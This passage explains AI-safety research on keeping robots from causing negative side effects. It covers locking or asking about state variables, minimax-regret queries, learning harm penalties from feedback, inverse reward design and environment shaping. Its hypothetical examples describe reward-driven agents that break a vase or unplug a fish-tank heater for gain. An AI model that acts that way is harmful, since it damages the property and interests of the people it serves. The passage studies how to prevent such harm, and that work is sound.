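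However, the program has to include every state, so it is impractical for large worlds. Zhang and colleagues mention approximate methods for such worlds, but these may no longer guarantee that the policy is safe.

### Which questions are worth asking

In Zhang and colleagues' example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The fastest route crosses a carpet and makes it dirty. Other routes avoid the carpet but require the robot to open an inner door, and some also require moving a box. The user knows whether the boxes contain something fragile, but the robot doesn't. The table adds invented rewards and a longer route with no side effects.

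| Route | What it changes | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Across the carpet | Carpet | 10 |
| Past box 1 | Box 1, inner door | 8 |
| Past box 2 | Box 2, inner door | 7 |
| Around all the boxes | Inner door | 5 |
| Long way round | Nothing | 2 |

Asking about every object in the building would be tedious for the user, so the robot first works out which answers could affect its plans. It starts by assuming that it may change everything. The best route then crosses the carpet, so the carpet is relevant. Next, it assumes that the carpet is locked, and the best route now involves box 1 and the inner door. With box 1 locked as well, box 2 becomes relevant. The robot keeps locking combinations of these variables until no new ones become relevant. A third box and an outside door are never relevant, because the robot would leave them alone whatever the user said.

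Trying every combination of the four relevant variables would mean solving 16 planning problems. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm skips 11 of them because it has already found the best route for those cases.

Suppose the robot may interrupt the user only once, to ask about two variables. It can judge each pair by its maximum regret, which is the most reward the robot could miss, depending on what the user would allow, by asking about that pair instead of another.

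| Pair to ask about | Worst case | Reward with the best other pair | Reward with this pair | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet and inner door | Only box 1 and the door are free | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Carpet and either box | Only box 1 and the door are free | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Any pair without the carpet | Only the carpet is free | 10 | 2 | 8 |

The robot asks about the carpet and the inner door because that pair has the smallest maximum regret. This is called a minimax-regret query, and it doesn't require estimating how likely the user is to say yes.

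Zhang and colleagues tested their search for a minimax-regret query on a 6-by-6 grid with 10 randomly placed carpets, each of which the user might or might not want to keep clean. The left column and top row never had carpets, so one safe path always existed. Over 1,500 trials, the search always found such a query, and it was much faster than checking every possible query. A method that needed less computation, which adds variables to the query greedily, did nearly as well for small queries. It fell furthest behind when the robot could ask about four out of ten relevant carpets. When the robot could ask about almost all of the carpets, even random queries were good.

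If the robot uses a rough approximation to choose its question, it may ask a less useful one, but it doesn't become less safe, because it still keeps the unknown variables fixed when it plans its route.

Users can also give answers between "free" and "locked". Zhang and colleagues call a door *revertible* if the robot may open it but has to return it to its original position by the end. This is similar to Weld and Etzioni's restore constraint. Closing a door takes only one extra step, so the robot usually gains more from finding out whether it may cross the carpet than whether it may leave the door open.

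### When the robot knows of no safe route

Without the long way round, the robot in the example would have no permitted route. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers this case. The robot asks about one variable at a time until it has a safe policy or can prove that none exists. Standing still doesn't count as a safe policy, because the robot has to reach its goal. Here the robot does need an estimate of how likely each variable is to be free.

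One of their examples has two routes that share a variable. In household terms, both routes go through the same closed door, then one crosses a rug and the other requires moving a box. The door is free with probability 0.5, and the rug and the box with probability 0.6 each. A robot that picks the route most likely to be safe, and first asks about the variable on it that is most likely to be free, starts with the rug or the box and needs 2.24 questions on average. A robot that asks about the door first needs only 1.7, because a "no" rules out both routes.

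The robot must learn either that every variable on one route is free, which gives it a safe policy, or that every route has at least one locked variable, which proves that no safe policy exists. Zhang and colleagues score each question by its likely progress toward both results. They tested two versions of this score on 6-by-6 grids with 10 to 14 carpets, running 200 trials for each setting. Both versions needed nearly as few questions as the best possible strategy. With 14 carpets, that strategy took about 41 seconds to compute each question, while the two scores took far less. On a 10-by-10 grid with 40 carpets, the more elaborate version came closest to an ideal robot that already knows the answers and asks only the questions it needs for proof.

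### Learning a penalty from feedback

If every route does some harm, a robot that must keep unowned variables fixed can only stop and tell the user. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, object that users may still want the task done with as little harm as possible, and may prefer some dirt on the rug to waiting ten times as long for a delivery.

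Their agent learns a penalty for side effects from feedback, then minimises it while giving up no more than a set amount of task performance, called the slack, as the warehouse robots do. They also calculate the slack needed to avoid side effects altogether by subtracting the best task reward without the harmful actions from the best task reward with them. For the parcel robot, this is 6 − 4 = 2.

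The experiments simulated two tasks, a robot pushing a box across a room with rugs and a car driving past puddles, each on five 15-by-15 grids. Mild side effects had a penalty of 5 and severe ones 10. The table compares the kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | What the person does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact penalties | Gives the penalty for randomly chosen actions | Much less harm after 500 answers |
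| Strict approval | Rejects every harmful action | Much less harm after 500 answers, but worse when some harm was unavoidable |
| Lenient approval | Rejects only severely harmful actions | Mild harm continued |
| Corrections | Watches the agent and replaces bad actions | Needed few corrections, but constant supervision |
| Demonstrations | Performs the whole task | More demonstrations did not always reduce harm |

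Strict approval did worse when harm was unavoidable because the agent couldn't tell mild side effects from severe ones. In those tests, the researchers set the slack at 15% of the expected task cost.

Five hundred answers is a lot to ask for a single chore, and some tests used up to 7,000. In the box-pushing task, the agent only had to learn how harm depends on whether it is pushing the box and what kind of surface it is on. Random questions are inefficient because many concern actions that could never do harm.

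*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) lets the agent choose in which states to ask for feedback and what kind to request. The agent groups similar states and asks more questions in the groups where recent answers contradicted its predictions the most. It rates each kind of feedback by how likely the person is to give it, how much effort it takes, and how well the agent has learned from it so far. It also gives a bonus to kinds it has rarely received, so that it doesn't settle on one too early.

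In four simulated tasks, this method caused about the same amount of harm as the alternatives, or less. Anand and Saisubramanian write that it did not substantially affect task performance. But in a city navigation task where some damage was unavoidable, its average cost of reaching the goal was 49, compared with 36 for an agent that ignored side effects and 51 for one that knew all the penalties in advance. No users took part in the tests. The feedback was simulated or came from existing recordings of people playing an Atari game, and the method assumes that feedback is immediate and correct.

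Under both methods, the agent initially assumes that its actions are harmless, which is the opposite of a lock's default. It will therefore break the vase unless the feedback it receives covers vases. With approval, a person can reject an action before the agent takes it. An agent that learns by trying actions and receiving penalties may have to break a vase first, so Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest using a simulator when this would be risky.

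### Treating the stated reward as evidence

An agent can also treat the reward its designers wrote as evidence about what they want, not as a complete statement of it, as Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose in *Inverse Reward Design*. A designer might test a reward on clean roads, for example, and not notice that it makes a car drive too fast on snow.

The inference assumes that designers choose a reward that leads to roughly the behaviour they want in the training environment, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states explicitly. The agent considers many possible true rewards and assigns more probability to those that would rate the training behaviour more highly. The stated reward provides no evidence about things that never appeared in training, so the agent remains uncertain about them.

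Uncertainty protects the vase only if the robot is also cautious. Suppose the training house had no vases, and the parcel robot considers it equally likely that breaking one is worth −10, 0 or 10 to the designers. On average, the short route is still worth 6 and the long one 4, so a robot that maximises the average breaks the vase. A cautious robot could instead maximise the worst case, which is −4 for the short route and 4 for the long one, so it would take the long route. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to be cautious, including taking the worst case for each state or for a whole trajectory, or comparing each state's reward with that of a familiar reference point.

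Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the combination of inference and cautious planning in a gridworld called Lavaland. The designer writes a reward for a world with grass, dirt and a target, and the robot then acts in a world that also contains lava. With the combination, the robot had an incentive to avoid the lava. This also worked in a harder version, in which the designer had not defined a variable for lava and the robot had to reason from raw observations. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that the algorithm does not scale to large, complex settings, as its inventors acknowledge.

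This method can also mislead the robot when the designers overlook something. Suppose the training house did have a vase on the short route, and the designers never noticed that it broke. Their reward made the robot take that route, so under the assumption about designers, breaking the vase probably loses them less than the 2 that the detour would. The robot then becomes more confident that vases don't matter. With a lock, the robot would still leave the vase alone, because the designers' failure to mention it doesn't count as permission.

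### Locks in a decomposed agent

None of these experiments used reward modules, but a decomposed agent gives its designers a convenient starting point. Checking the scopes for coverage produces a list of unowned variables, which is a first list of what to lock or ask about. For the household robot, the designers might begin like this:

| State variable | Initial status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt, cup, battery | Free | The tasks require changing them |
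| Position of the robot | Free | The robot can't do anything without moving |
| Fish | Locked | Their death is irreversible, and nobody wants it |
| Papers on the desk | Unknown | Some may be rubbish |
| Kitchen door | Unknown | The residents may want it open for the cat |
| Aquarium heater | Unknown | The robot gains by unplugging it |

The door and the heater are owned, but the designers need to include them too, because the modules can have a reason to change them. The list should therefore start with every variable outside all scopes, and the designers can then free those the robot has to change, such as its position.

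Freeing a variable permits changes in both directions. The dirt is free so that the robot can remove it, but the robot may then also spread it. The cleaning module's reward discourages spreading it, so a free variable is less of a risk if it is in a module's scope.

The relevance test shortens the list of questions. If the robot never has a reason to go near the desk, it doesn't need to ask about the papers. But both the test and the linear program need a model of the whole world, which modules that learn action values don't have.

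In a simpler design, the arbitrator excludes any action that would immediately change a locked or unknown variable, then chooses the remaining action with the highest sum. This protects the vase, but the robot may still enter the narrow passage that leads to it and get stuck there. Sarsa modules trained with this restriction can learn to avoid the passage, because they evaluate the actions the robot actually takes. If the vase is always in the same place, the delivery module doesn't have to observe it, since its values for the passage will fall when the robot never completes a delivery from there.

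The arbitrator may need to track only a few variables to check each action. To protect the flowers in the bunny's world, it only has to track the bunny's position and the flowers. To prevent delayed harm, it also has to track whatever influences the locked variable. For the fish, that means the heater and how long it has been unplugged.

However, checking each lock separately can miss conflicts between them. If the robot can leave its spot only by breaking the vase or scattering the papers, each check finds a way out that respects its own lock, but no way out respects both.

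### What locks and questions cannot cover

Zhang and colleagues assume that variables change only if the robot changes them. In a real house, a resident may move the papers while the robot is working. Every later state then differs from the starting state, so the linear program would find no permitted policy. Impact penalties with a starting-state baseline have the same problem, and the solution used there, the inaction baseline, could also be used for a lock.

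Questions about single variables can also miss harmful combinations. A resident may agree that the robot can wet the hall floor and open the front door, without considering that a visitor could come in and slip. Zhang and colleagues allow for conditional permissions, such as leaving inner doors open only while the outside doors are shut. But in the worst case, the robot has to compute as many policies as there are states.

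The user also has to understand the question. Someone who has forgotten about the fish could say yes to "May I unplug the heater?" Zhang and colleagues assume that the robot and the user share a description of the world. In their survey of side effects, Saisubramanian and colleagues call it a largely open problem to describe states and actions so that people can interpret them when an agent asks.

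If a variable is missing from the agent's model, the agent can neither lock it nor ask about it. As with impact penalties, locks on other variables may protect it indirectly, since a robot forbidden to move a box will not break the glasses inside. But if the model has no variable for scratches on the floor, the robot can drag furniture around without violating any lock. Missing variables also limit learning from feedback. When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the surface type from the box-pushing robot's state, the robot became worse at learning to avoid the rug.

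A person can protect such objects by changing the environment instead of the agent. Saisubramanian and colleagues call this *environment shaping*. In a simulated room with a rug and a vase, they gave a simulated designer 24 possible changes, such as covering the rug or moving the vase into a corner. The robot's state contained only its position and whether it was pushing a box. After seeing at most five of the robot's routes, the designer could choose a change that prevented the side effects without altering the robot's policy. Learning from feedback failed in the same room, partly because the robot had no variable for the rug or the vase and partly because the researchers allowed it no slack.

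Environment shaping still depends on somebody recognising the danger, and delayed harm, such as the death of the fish, is easy to miss.
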